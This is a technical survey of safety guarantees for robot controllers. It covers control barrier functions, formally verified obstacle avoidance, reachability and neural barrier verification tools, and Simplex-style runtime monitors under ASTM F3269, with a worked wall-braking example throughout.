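The safe set has to shrink because, in the worst case, the floor's slope leaves the robot only 1.5 m/s² of braking. The new barrier is h = d − v²/(2 × 1.5), the same as for a robot that may lose a quarter of its braking. Full braking then keeps h from falling on any slope within the bound.

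### Constraints on position and limits on input

Designers often start with the constraint itself as h, which for the wall robot gives h = d. Its rate of change is −v, which doesn't contain the input u. The controller can influence d only by changing the speed, so its current choice of u cannot make ḣ satisfy a condition now. Control theorists say that this h has relative degree 2 because u first appears in its second derivative.

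A high-order barrier function solves this by adding a second function,

h₂ = ḣ + γ₁h = γ₁d − v,

and applying the barrier condition to it, with a rate γ₂. If h₂ stays nonnegative, then ḣ ≥ −γ₁h, and so d stays nonnegative as well. For the wall robot the resulting limit is

u ≤ γ₁γ₂d − (γ₁ + γ₂)v.

The controller keeps the robot in states where d ≥ 0 and v ≤ γ₁d. Ames and colleagues use the same construction for a simulated two-legged robot, DURUS, walking on stepping stones. Keeping the swinging foot between two circles makes it land on the next stone. The motors control the foot's acceleration, so these constraints on its position have relative degree 2.

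This barrier can fail if the robot's brakes are limited. At the edge of the set, where v = γ₁d, the robot must brake at γ₁v or harder. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* uses γ₁ = 4.5 per second in its wall simulation, so a robot moving at 2 m/s at the edge of the set must brake at 9 m/s² or harder. The guarantee holds in that paper's model, which has no limit on acceleration, but it would not hold for a robot with b = 2 m/s².

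A smaller γ₁ requires less braking but makes the set smaller. To start inside the set with speed v and distance d, the robot needs γ₁ to be at least v/d, and to stay within its braking limit at that speed, it needs γ₁ to be at most b/v. A value of γ₁ can meet both conditions only if d is at least v²/b, which is twice the stopping distance. At 2 m/s, this barrier requires a distance of 2 m, although the robot can stop in 1 m.

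Ames and colleagues describe another construction that accounts for input limits from the start. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre the machine can carry out, such as full braking, and defines h at each state as the lowest value the constraint function would reach during the manoeuvre. For the wall robot, h is its distance from the wall when it stops, d − v²/(2b). The manoeuvre is then always a permitted input that satisfies the barrier condition. Their theorem requires the constraint function and the controlled dynamics to be smooth and the lowest point to be unique. For complicated machines, h and its slope are difficult to calculate.

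### Between two control steps

The proofs so far assume that the controller adjusts its input continuously, but a digital controller measures the state, chooses an input and holds it until the next step. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) points out that the invariant set then needs a new definition based on a backup controller that also holds each input for a full step.

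Suppose the wall robot is 1.05 m away at 2 m/s, so it has 0.05 m to spare, and its designer has chosen α = 20 per second. The barrier condition permits any u up to −1 m/s², which is half of full braking. If the controller holds that input for 0.1 s, the robot travels 0.195 m and slows to 1.9 m/s. It is now 0.855 m from the wall and needs 0.90 m to stop. It will hit the wall at about 0.4 m/s, although its controller satisfied the condition when it chose the input.

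Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several margins that rule this out. One multiplies the furthest the state can move in a step by how sharply the barrier condition can change with the state. Another relies on a bound η on how strongly h can curve downward during a step. For a step of length T it requires

ḣ ≥ −(γ/T)h + Tη/2,

with γ between 0 and 1. At a time τ into the step, h is at least its starting value plus ḣτ − ητ²/2. Substituting the condition gives

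h(τ) ≥ (1 − γτ/T)h(0) + ητ(T − τ)/2.

Neither term is negative between 0 and T, so the system is safe throughout the step. Breeden and colleagues prove that this margin is at most half the first one. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation, their conditions let the machines complete tasks that were infeasible under an earlier method.

For the wall robot with steps of 0.1 s, γ/T can be at most 10 per second, which rules out the α of 20. If the robot's acceleration is at most 1 m/s², η is 1.5 m/s² and the margin Tη/2 is 0.075 m/s. Even full braking then fails the condition when h is below 7.5 mm. Full braking is still safe there because it keeps h constant, so the condition is slightly stricter than necessary.

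*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) avoids derivatives by comparing the current value of h with its predicted value at the end of the step, plus a buffer for what happens during the step. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) gives a weaker guarantee that the system stays in a slightly larger set if the error from holding the input is small enough, so the system may still violate the original constraint by a small amount.

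### Proofs that a computer checks

A proof for a real controller combines many cases, and people make mistakes in long case analyses. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved obstacle avoidance in KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. In the same work, they used its successor, KeYmaera X, to generate the run-time monitors.

Both programs use differential dynamic logic, in which an engineer writes the controller and the physics together as a hybrid program. The program can assign values, test conditions, choose between alternatives, repeat steps, and let time pass under a differential equation. The wall robot's program repeats two parts:

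1. **Control:** Brake fully, or stay put if already at rest, or accelerate at A if the distance passes a safety test.
2. **Motion:** Let the distance and speed change under the chosen acceleration for any time up to ε, without the speed becoming negative.

The program doesn't specify which alternative the controller picks, so a proof must cover all of them. The proof then applies to any controller that always picks one of these alternatives, however it chooses. In the logic, [program]G means that G holds after every possible run, and ⟨program⟩G means that G holds after at least one. A safety theorem has the form "start → [program]G".

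To prove it, the engineer supplies a loop invariant, a property that holds at the start, implies safety, and survives each repetition of the program. For the wall robot this is d > v²/(2b). Braking preserves it because the spare distance stays constant. If the robot accelerates for the full time ε, it travels εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε. Its new stopping distance is

(v + Aε)²/(2b) = v²/(2b) + (A/b)(εv + Aε²/2).

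Adding the distance travelled gives the test from the first section, d > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv). A robot that passes the test still satisfies the invariant at the next control step.

Solving the equations of motion for curved paths would introduce sines and cosines, which make the arithmetic undecidable. Mitsch and colleagues instead use differential invariants, which are properties the prover can confirm from the equations' derivatives, much as with a barrier certificate. One such invariant is that the robot never leaves a square around its last position, and the square grows with the distance the robot could have driven.

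The prover found 85% of the proof steps automatically. The researchers supplied the invariants and simplified some of the arithmetic.

### What the ground-robot proofs cover

The robot in these proofs moves in two dimensions along circular arcs. It follows the dynamic window method, which considers only arcs on which the robot could stop before reaching an obstacle. Mitsch and colleagues proved four safety properties.

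| Property | Guarantee | Assumption about obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Static safety | The robot never touches an obstacle | They do not move |
| Passive safety | The robot is at rest if a collision happens | They stay below a known speed V |
| Passive friendly safety | The robot also leaves obstacles room to stop | They also have a known minimum braking strength and maximum reaction time |
| Passive orientation safety | Passive safety toward obstacles in view, and the robot can stop within the area it has seen | They stay below V, and those out of view are responsible for avoiding the robot |

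Passive friendly safety prevents a robot from stopping where an approaching vehicle can no longer avoid it. It adds V²/(2b₀) + τV to the required distance, where b₀ is the obstacle's braking strength and τ its reaction time. For a person walking at 1 m/s who reacts in 0.5 s and slows at 2 m/s², this adds 0.75 m, so the robot from the first section needs 3.05 m instead of 2.3 m. The theorem uses both kinds of statement in the logic because it must show that every run of the robot leaves the obstacle at least one way to stop without a collision.

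The speeds, accelerations and delays are symbols, so one proof covers all their values. The same formula can therefore set speed limits. With A = b = 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 s, a robot may drive at up to 1.85 m/s with 1.25 m of clearance, but only about 0.6 m/s with 0.25 m.

The basic models assume that the robot knows its position and speed exactly, but further theorems allow a bounded error in either. With an error of up to 0.1 m/s, a robot that measures 2 m/s must assume it is moving at 2.1 m/s, so the required distance to a fixed obstacle rises from 1.2 m to about 1.31 m. The model still assumes that the robot can tell exactly when it has stopped. In the theorem on weakened brakes from the first section, the loss of braking can change between control steps but not during one. Mitsch and colleagues treat these errors in separate models, so the theorem for an uncertain position doesn't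 cover uncertain speed or weak brakes.

The simplest safety tests are quite cautious because they measure distance along the axes of the map instead of in a straight line, and they ignore how the path curves. A robot circling at 4 m/s on a radius of about 0.32 m completes two laps in a second and never gets more than 0.64 m from where it began. The simple test would reserve 4 m for that second. Mitsch and colleagues prove that the robot can safely use the obstacle's distance from the circle instead, which allows such manoeuvres.

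### Hidden states that grow without bound

A barrier function limits only the quantities it contains. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show that a controller can satisfy its barrier condition forever while other parts of the state grow without bound. One of their examples has three state variables, with

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = u, ẋ₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃.

The only constraint is that x₁ stays nonnegative. An ordinary feedback controller brings all three variables to a chosen target, whether a is −1 or 1. When Choi and colleagues add a high-order barrier for x₁, the system still reaches its target if a = −1, but if a = 1, x₃ grows exponentially even though x₁ remains nonnegative.

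This happens because the barrier keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ nonnegative, so their sum, 3x₁ + x₂, is also nonnegative. This sum drives x₃, so it can push x₃ up but never down. The unfiltered controller relied on making the sum negative. With the filter, if x₃ starts at 1 and a = 1, x₃ exceeds 22,000 after 10 seconds.

The constraint causes part of the problem. With a = 1, the difference x₃ − x₁ grows at the rate (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁. If x₃ starts above x₁, the difference therefore grows exponentially under *any* controller that keeps x₁ nonnegative. If x₃ starts between 0 and x₁, a controller with unlimited inputs could still bring it down by reducing x₁ very quickly, but the barrier condition does not allow x₁ to fall that fast.

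The objection doesn't contradict the invariance theorem, which gives no guarantee about x₃. If a large x₃ would damage the machine, the constraint set should have limited it. With that limit, the set defined by the barrier would extend outside the constraint set, so it would not be a safe set. But designers often write down only the obvious constraint, and Choi and colleagues show that adding a filter for that constraint can destabilise a previously stable system.

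A theorem gives conditions under which the whole state can stay bounded. They adapt the older minimum-phase condition from control theory, which requires the remaining states to settle while a controller holds the output at zero. With a barrier, the output only has to stay nonnegative, so the new condition requires the remaining states to settle under some feedback rule that always satisfies the barrier inequality, with or without a margin. The theorem also requires them to settle strongly enough, and the barrier's decay rates, such as γ₁ and γ₂, to be large enough. For linear systems with one input, the minimum-phase condition holds only if the remaining states settle on their own, as x₃ does when a = −1.

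A simulated cart balancing a pole shows why the decay rates matter. The barrier keeps the pole within 60 degrees of upright. With an ordinary filter, the pole stays within this limit but the cart drifts away. A controller designed to settle the cart still lets it drift when both decay rates are 2 per second, but settles it when both are 10 per second.

These conditions are sufficient, but Choi and colleagues leave open whether weaker ones would also be. The conditions imply that the state can stay bounded, but not that it will under every controller that satisfies the barrier. In the linear example with a = 1, a second input acting directly on x₃ lets the controller stabilise x₃ while still respecting the barrier.

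The theory assumes unlimited inputs, which is a serious restriction for real machines. Fast decay rates help keep the hidden states bounded, but the wall robot with limited brakes needed a slow rate. A designer may find that no rate meets both needs.

### The model and the machine

Checking a proof by computer makes an error in the reasoning very unlikely, but the proof still covers only what the model contains. Mitsch and colleagues cite an earlier project that used another prover, Isabelle, to verify that a C program correctly implements the dynamic window method. That project analysed the robot's motion only by hand, while Mitsch and colleagues verified the motion but not the C program. Together, the two proofs would still not cover physical conditions outside their models, such as whether the tyres grip the floor.

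Only measurements of the real machine can show whether the model fits it. The monitors that Mitsch and colleagues generate check whether the model could have produced the change between successive measurements. On a wet floor where the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², the robot slows by 0.15 m/s in a tenth of a second instead of 0.2 m/s, and a monitor with accurate enough sensors can detect this. But the difference appears only once the robot brakes. If the robot starts braking 1 m from the wall at 2 m/s, it can't stop in time.

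## Computing safe sets and checking them with solvers

The wall robot's safe set has a short formula because the robot has only two state variables and full braking is always its safest action. Engineers rarely have such a formula for an arm with six joints or a drone among moving obstacles. They can instead compute a safe set from the dynamics, or propose a set and check it with a solver. Both approaches require much more computation as the number of state variables grows, and many programs limit this computation by returning an answer that is only approximately correct.

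### Removing states round by round

Suppose the wall robot moves on a grid. Its distance from the wall is a whole number of cells from 0 to 7, and its speed is 0, 1, 2 or 3 cells per step, which gives 32 states. In each step, the robot moves forward by its speed, and then the controller changes the speed by at most one.

The algorithm begins with all 32 states, since none of them is past the wall. In each round it removes every state from which no permitted input leads to a state still in the set. The table gives the smallest distance that remains at each speed.

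| Speed | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Round 1 removes the six states from which the robot hits the wall in the next step, such as distance 2 at speed 3. Round 2 removes three more, including distance 2 at speed 2. From there the robot would reach distance 0 with a speed of at least 1, and round 1 removed all such states. Round 3 removes only distance 5 at speed 3. Round 4 removes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

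From each of the 22 remaining states, some input leads to another remaining state, so they form a safe set. This set is maximal because the robot hits the wall from every removed state, whatever the controller does. The required distance is v(v + 1)/2, which is the usual braking distance v²/2 for b = 1, plus v/2 because the grid robot slows down only at the end of each step.

If a moving robot may slide one extra cell in each step, the algorithm has to allow for the worst case, which raises the required distances at speeds 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 5 and 9 cells. On this grid, no state with speed 3 then remains in the safe set.

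On a finite grid the algorithm always ends, since every round but the last removes at least one state. With real-valued states it may continue forever, and stopping early can leave unsafe states in the set. After round 2, for example, the set still contains distance 5 at speed 3, from which a collision is unavoidable.

Engineers can avoid this problem by working outward from a small set known to be safe. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard version that starts with the states in which a robot can stay at rest. It then adds all states from which the robot can reach one of these within M steps without breaking a constraint. On the grid, M = 1 adds the states with speed 1 and a distance of at least 1, and M = 3 completes the set of 22. Every intermediate set is safe too, because the robot can always come to rest and stay there.

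### Hamilton–Jacobi reachability

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability assigns each state a number rather than just labeling it safe or unsafe. Let g(x) be a function, such as the distance to the wall, that is nonnegative when state x breaks no rule. The value V(x) is the lowest g the system will ever reach from x if the controller acts to keep g high and the disturbance lowers it as much as possible. The maximal safe set consists of the states where V is at least 0.

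In discrete time, the computation starts with V₀ = g and repeats

Vₖ₊₁(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over w of Vₖ(next state) }.

For the grid robot without disturbances, the value at distance 5 and speed 3 starts at 5 and falls to 2, 0 and then −1. It becomes negative in round 3, the same round in which the earlier algorithm removed that state. In continuous time, the recursion becomes a partial differential equation called the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation. When the original wall robot is at rest or approaching the wall, the solution is the spare distance d − v²/(2b).

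Numerical solvers usually store V at the points of a grid, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a grid has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six, which takes 4 terabytes to store at four bytes per value. A drone model with 12 variables would need 10²⁴ points. The solution is also approximate between grid points, so V may have the wrong sign near the edge of the set unless the engineer adds an error bound.

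Neural networks can represent V without a grid, but they introduce their own errors. To limit the effect of these errors, Derajić uses the fact that V(x) never exceeds g(x), since the lowest future value of g cannot be higher than its present value. The network learns only a nonnegative correction, which the method subtracts from g. For the wall robot, the correction is v²/(2b). However wrong the network is, its predicted safe set never overlaps an obstacle that g represents. But if it predicts a correction of 0.8 m at 2 m/s when the true value is 1 m, it will wrongly classify a robot 0.9 m from the wall as safe.

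Derajić also replaces the grid solver that produces the training data with a tree search. For many robots, the input enters the dynamics linearly, so the best input lies at a corner of the permitted range, such as full braking or full acceleration. The search estimates V by trying sequences of these corner inputs. This method produced barrier candidates for systems with up to 13 state variables, though each candidate must still be proved valid.

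### Polytopes, zonotopes and ellipsoids

Another way to avoid a grid is to describe the whole set with a few numbers. A polytope is a region defined by a list of linear inequalities, such as limits on a robot's speed and position. If the dynamics and constraints are linear, each round of the removal algorithm turns one polytope into another, but the list of inequalities can grow quickly. To find the states for which a suitable input exists, the algorithm can combine every inequality that limits the input from above with every one that limits it from below. Ten of each can produce 100 new inequalities, and the algorithm combines inequalities again in the next round.

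A zonotope is a polytope described by a centre and a list of arrows. It contains every point you can reach by starting at the centre and adding all the arrows, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. To apply a linear step to the whole set, a program multiplies the centre and the arrows by a matrix, which takes little computation even with many variables. Disturbances add new arrows, so programs occasionally replace several arrows with fewer that cover a slightly larger region.

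Zonotopes are often much more accurate than boxes. Suppose a system rotates a square of possible states by 45 degrees in each step. If a program encloses the result in an upright box after each step, the box's sides grow by a factor of √2 each time. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box's sides are 16 times as long as the square's. A zonotope can represent the rotated square exactly at every step.

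Programs often use such shapes to compute which states the system can reach from an initial set. This shows where the system could be during the next few seconds but does not by itself prove that it stays safe forever. For a discrete-time system, if the set of reachable states at some later step fits inside the initial set, the union of the sets computed up to then is invariant. The system then stays safe forever if no state in that union violates a constraint.

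Louedec, Jaulin and Viel (2023), in *Computational tractable guaranteed numerical method to study the stability*, check whether an ellipsoid is invariant by looking at a single small step. Let ‖x‖ measure size so that the ellipsoid's boundary is at ‖x‖ = 1. Moving from a boundary point along its current velocity ẋ for a time δ gives

‖x + δẋ‖² = 1 + 2δ⟨x, ẋ⟩ + δ²‖ẋ‖².

If the new point is inside the ellipsoid, the left side is at most 1, so ⟨x, ẋ⟩ cannot be positive. The velocity therefore does not point outward, which is Nagumo's condition. This conclusion is exact, even though the straight step only approximates the system's path.

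The program covers all boundary points and disturbances at once by using interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain it. It encloses all possible endpoints in a second ellipsoid and checks that this fits inside the first. Louedec and colleagues verified a nine-variable example in which five robots follow one another around a circular road. The computation required for their main matrix operations grows between the square and the cube of the number of variables, whereas it grows exponentially for an earlier interval method that splits the space into boxes.

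The ellipsoid check takes little computation, but it has two limitations. The engineer must supply both the controller and a candidate ellipsoid, and the program may fail to verify a good candidate. In a pendulum example, it verified one ellipse but could not verify a copy shrunk by a factor of √10, even with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. The smaller ellipse is also invariant, and the box-splitting method can prove it. A failed ellipsoid check therefore leaves open whether the candidate is safe.

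### Sum-of-squares programming

For systems described by polynomials, a solver can look for an algebraic proof. A square is never negative, so a polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative either. Consider the system ẋ = x³ − x and the candidate h = 0.81 − x², which is nonnegative for x between −0.9 and 0.9. Its rate of change is

ḣ = −2x(x³ − x) = 2x² − 2x⁴ = 2x²h + 0.38x².

Both 2x² and 0.38x² are nonnegative everywhere, so ḣ cannot be negative when h is nonnegative. This proves that the interval is invariant, with no need to check individual states.

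Sum-of-squares programming automates the search for such equations. The solver writes a polynomial as zᵀQz, where z is a list of terms such as 1, x and x², and Q is a symmetric matrix. The polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when some such Q has no negative eigenvalues. Semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices, can find this Q if it exists.

The matrix Q grows quickly with the number of state variables. For a polynomial of degree six, Q has 10 rows with two variables, 84 with six, and 5,456 with 30, or about 15 million distinct entries in the last case. Also, some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares, so the solver can fail on a valid barrier.

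Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, add that these methods generally require the dynamics, inputs and barrier to be polynomial. The engineer must also choose suitable terms for the barrier. For Darboux, one of the paper's two-variable benchmarks, solvers of this type reportedly can't find a barrier of degree below six, even though the benchmark's equations are only quadratic.

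### Training a neural barrier function

A neural network can represent more complicated shapes than a low-degree polynomial, and the engineer need not choose its terms in advance. The usual procedure, called counterexample-guided synthesis, has four steps:

1. Train a network B on sampled states to be a barrier function.
2. Search for states that violate the barrier conditions.
3. Add any such states to the training data and train again.
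4. When the search finds no more, try to prove that none exist.

The proof must show that B is negative at every state outside the constraint set and that, wherever B is nonnegative, some permitted input satisfies the control barrier condition. For most robot models the condition is linear in the input, so the solver only has to check the corners of the permitted input range.

Vertovec and colleagues first train the network to distinguish states that satisfy the constraints from states that do not, then gradually add the barrier condition. The loss function gives extra weight to the forbidden states with the highest values of B, because errors there are the most dangerous. This training does not guarantee that the final network is valid.

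A search that finds no counterexample does not prove that the condition holds everywhere. If the condition fails in one ten-thousandth of the state space, 10,000 random samples will miss the faulty region with a probability of about 37%. With many variables, the faulty region can easily be smaller than this. A region that covers a tenth of the range of each of six variables occupies only a millionth of the space. Following the network's gradient toward likely violations improves the search but still cannot prove that there are none.

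### Verifying a network with linear bounds

A sound verifier covers every state, including those between the samples. Vertovec and colleagues do this by dividing the state space into small regions and bounding each nonlinear part of the barrier condition above and below by linear functions, which are easy to minimise.

The method first bounds the network's output. Each neuron applies a curved function, tanh in the experiments, and the method encloses the relevant piece of the curve between two straight lines. For example, a simpler neuron that computes max(0, y) has an output between 0 and (y + 1)/2 when y is between −1 and 1. Combining such lines layer by layer gives linear lower and upper bounds on B across the region.

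The barrier condition also contains the gradient of B, which is harder to bound. By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of matrices, one for each layer, whose entries change with the state. The method therefore has to bound products of two varying quantities, and it uses McCormick relaxation for this. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, for example, then

xy ≥ 0 and xy ≥ x + y − 1.

The product is 0.25 at the centre of this square, while both lower bounds are 0. Halving the sides of a square divides the error at its centre by four. Vertovec and colleagues average the two lower bounds, which also gives a valid lower bound.

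The dynamics also need bounds, which the method gets from a first-order Taylor expansion and a guaranteed limit on the remainder. It then uses McCormick relaxation again to bound the product of the gradient and the dynamics, which gives a linear function that never exceeds the left side of the barrier condition.

The regions are simplices, which are triangles for two variables and tetrahedra for three. A linear function on a simplex is lowest at a corner, so the verifier evaluates it only at the corners. If the lowest value is nonnegative, the condition holds throughout the simplex. If the opposite bounds prove a violation, the candidate is invalid. Otherwise, the verifier splits the simplex across its longest edge and tries again on both halves. A graphics processor handles many simplices at once.

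The comparison used six benchmarks and the solver dReal, which handles nonlinear formulas directly. Four benchmarks have two state variables, one has three and one has four. The linear-bound method verified all six networks.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Time with linear bounds | Regions examined | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1.66 s | 1,432 | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 5.83 s | 3,554 | 1,820 s |
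| 64, 64 | 25.4 s | 25,446 | Timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 145 s | 9,142 | Timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 5.86 s | 4,608 | N/A |
| 64, 64 | 2,147 s | 3,026,098 | N/A |

Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster. Checking the largest network took only 145 seconds, although each of its regions took far longer to check than each region of the smaller networks. The slowest case used one of the smaller networks but needed about three million regions. Network size was therefore not the main obstacle in these experiments.

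For robots with dozens of state variables, there are probably too many regions to check. In the slowest case, an old desktop computer checked about 1,400 regions per second. A six-joint arm has 12 state variables if each joint has a position and a speed. Dividing each variable's range into only ten pieces gives a trillion regions, which would take that computer more than 20 years. A thousand such computers could finish in about eight days, but with 20 variables they would need over two million years.

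Real verifiers split regions only where necessary, so some problems will need fewer regions than this. But ten pieces per variable may be too few. No benchmark in the table has more than four variables, so three million regions correspond to at least 40 pieces per variable.

Contracts offer one way to reduce the computation, by letting engineers check subsystems separately. If each variable's range is divided into ten pieces, a system with eight variables has 100 million regions, while two subsystems with four variables each have 20,000 in total. This works only if engineers can find contracts under which each subsystem is safe without access to the other's full state.

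### Verification tools in 2026

General-purpose network verifiers can now check barrier conditions too. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to do this with α,β-CROWN. The verifier accepts any supported combination of controller, dynamics and barrier, and adds the gradient calculation automatically. It only accepts boxes as input regions, so the engineer encloses the safe set in a box and uses the verifier to check that, at every state in the box, either h is negative or the barrier condition holds.

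α,β-CROWN first uses gradients to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes linear bounds for the whole box, and if these are inconclusive it begins splitting. It can process tens of thousands of smaller boxes at once. A common rule is to split the variable with the greatest effect on the bound, which is the width of its range multiplied by its coefficient. The program returns "verified", "falsified" or, if it runs out of time, "unknown".

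Engineers can also train the network to be easier to verify. In certified training, the loss function includes the verifier's lower bound, so training raises the bound used in the later proof. Li, Zhong and colleagues report that, for a related stability condition on a drone moving in a vertical plane, this produced a model that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

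Two competitions compare such tools. ARCH-COMP has a category for control systems that contain neural networks, and *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) cites its 2025 report. VNN-COMP focuses on the networks themselves. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. α,β-CROWN won, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

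We can learn little from these totals about robots with many state variables. One competition network has 138 million parameters and about 150,000 inputs, but its problems concern small changes to particular images, while a barrier proof has to cover the entire state space. The competition's benchmark for neural safety certificates, cersyve, does require this, but its nine control tasks have only two to six state variables. Its networks, which include the dynamics and the controller, have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters.

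### Wrong answers and rounding errors

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Ladner and colleagues recorded no wrong answers or missing counterexamples for Vibecheck, one for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a late bug. But nobody knows the correct answer to many of the problems, so a false proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Two benchmarks address this, one with answers known in advance and the other with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

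One entrant, SobolBox, reports that some properties hold without proving that they do. It samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports success if the range it finds contains no violation, although the true range may be wider. Its developer describes such answers as high-confidence but unsound, and the competition recorded 204 of them. An engineer who sees only the word "verified" needs to know whether the program proved the property.

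Rounding can also invalidate a proof. Proofs are usually written for real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, adding 10⁻⁸ to 1 gives exactly 1. If a verifier computes a minimum of 10⁻⁹ for the barrier condition, the true minimum could be negative.

VNN-COMP had to change its rules because of this problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both answers counted as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output missed by up to 10⁻⁴, the tool still received full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases remain, because the program that checks the outputs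 also rounds.

Interval arithmetic accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors if the program always rounds the lower end of a range down and the upper end up. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, offers bounds that account for floating-point errors when it runs on an ordinary processor. A verifier without this feature can require the barrier condition to hold with a margin larger than its total rounding error, but someone must first bound that error. A longer-term aim of the competition is for tools to output proofs that a smaller, simpler program could check.

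### Learned sets without a proof

When a robot has more state variables than verifiers can handle, engineers often use an approximate safe set. Lunardi and colleagues list several methods for learning such a set, including one tested on systems with up to 16 state variables. They warn that a set that is not exactly control invariant loses its guarantee, even if it lies entirely inside the maximal safe set.

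For example, suppose a network reproduces all of the grid robot's 22 safe states except distance 3 at speed 2. Every state in the smaller set is still safe. But from distance 6 at speed 3, the robot's only safe next state is the missing one, so a controller that must stay in the set has no permitted input.

Lunardi and colleagues therefore define larger classes of sets, which the robot may leave for a limited number of steps as long as it breaks no constraint and returns. On the grid, the robot passes through the missing state and can return to the set one step later, at distance 1 and speed 1. The controller plans several steps ahead, so it can check that such a return exists. If the learned set lies inside a suitable control invariant set, the robot can also abort safely when the controller finds no new plan.

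In simulations of a six-joint arm, these controllers violated fewer constraints than existing methods. The theorems still assume that the learned set belongs to one of the larger classes or lies inside a suitable safe set, and training a network does not prove this. Lunardi and colleagues suggest that the larger classes may be easier to compute and certify. Their measurements support this, but they say they have not tested it thoroughly.

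## Enforcing the safe set while the system runs

A robot's main controller may be a neural network too large for any verifier, or a program whose supplier will not release the source code. Many designers therefore leave it unverified and check its commands while the robot runs. A small monitor tests whether each command would keep the robot in its safe set. If a command fails, a simple fallback controller takes over. For the wall robot, the monitor can be a single inequality about stopping distance, and the fallback can be full braking. A proof about the monitor and fallback holds whatever the main controller does, so engineers can retrain or replace the main controller without redoing the proof. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, recommend such mechanisms for controllers built from data, which often lack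 formal guarantees.

### Simplex and ASTM F3269-21

Seto and colleagues named this arrangement the Simplex architecture in 1998. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues describe in *ASTM F3269* how Sha applied it to aerospace in 2001, with a high-assurance controller protecting a high-performance one. Sha called the idea "using simplicity to control complexity".

ASTM, an international standards organisation, publishes a version for aircraft as F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It covers the untrusted function and four trusted components around it.

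| Component | Task | Wall robot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function (untrusted) | Carries out the mission | A neural network that drives the robot |
| Input manager | Checks data before the trusted components use it | A comparison of the distance sensor with the wheel speed |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and selects who is in control | The stopping-distance test |
| Switch | Passes on commands from the selected source only | A relay between the network and the brake controller |
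| Recovery function | Keeps the system in a safe state | Full braking |

The complex function can be anything that lacks the usual aviation evidence, such as a machine-learning system or a mature car component. A human can also fill this role, or act as the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted components need the same assurance level as the job they protect. If flight control requires level A, the strictest level, the monitor, switch and recovery function must all reach level A. This design lets manufacturers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval.

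The standard lets the designer choose the algorithms. The methods in the previous two sections can supply the boundary at which the monitor acts.

### What designers must prove

The monitor must act early enough for the fallback to work. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) preserves, as marked deletions, wording from the 2017 edition that adds up the delays in the inputs, the decision and the recovery function. Suppose the wall robot's sensors take up to 0.05 s, the monitor and switch another 0.05 s, and the brakes 0.1 s to engage. At a constant 2 m/s, the robot travels 0.4 m during this 0.2 s delay, so the monitor's threshold rises from 1 m to 1.4 m.

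The fallback must keep the system safe from every state in which it might take over. Nagarajan and colleagues require each operating point to have a monitor that can detect misbehaviour there and a recovery function that can handle it. For example, if the robot's sensor has a range of 3 m, the monitor can protect it only up to about 3.1 m/s, even at constant speed with the delay above. Where an operating point isn't covered, designers must add monitors and recovery functions or forbid operation there.

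The switch must follow the monitor's signal even when the main controller sends corrupted data. It also needs a rule for returning control. If it returns control as soon as the robot is back inside the boundary, a faulty main controller may immediately push the robot out again, and control will alternate rapidly between the main and backup controllers. A designer can prevent this by requiring the robot to be some distance inside the boundary before the switch returns control.

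If the model is right, these conditions imply by induction that the robot never reaches a state from which the fallback would fail. The fallback can keep the robot safe from its starting state. The monitor accepts a command only if the fallback could still keep the robot safe afterwards. If the monitor rejects a command, the fallback takes over from a state in which it is already known to work.

### Four kinds of safety filter

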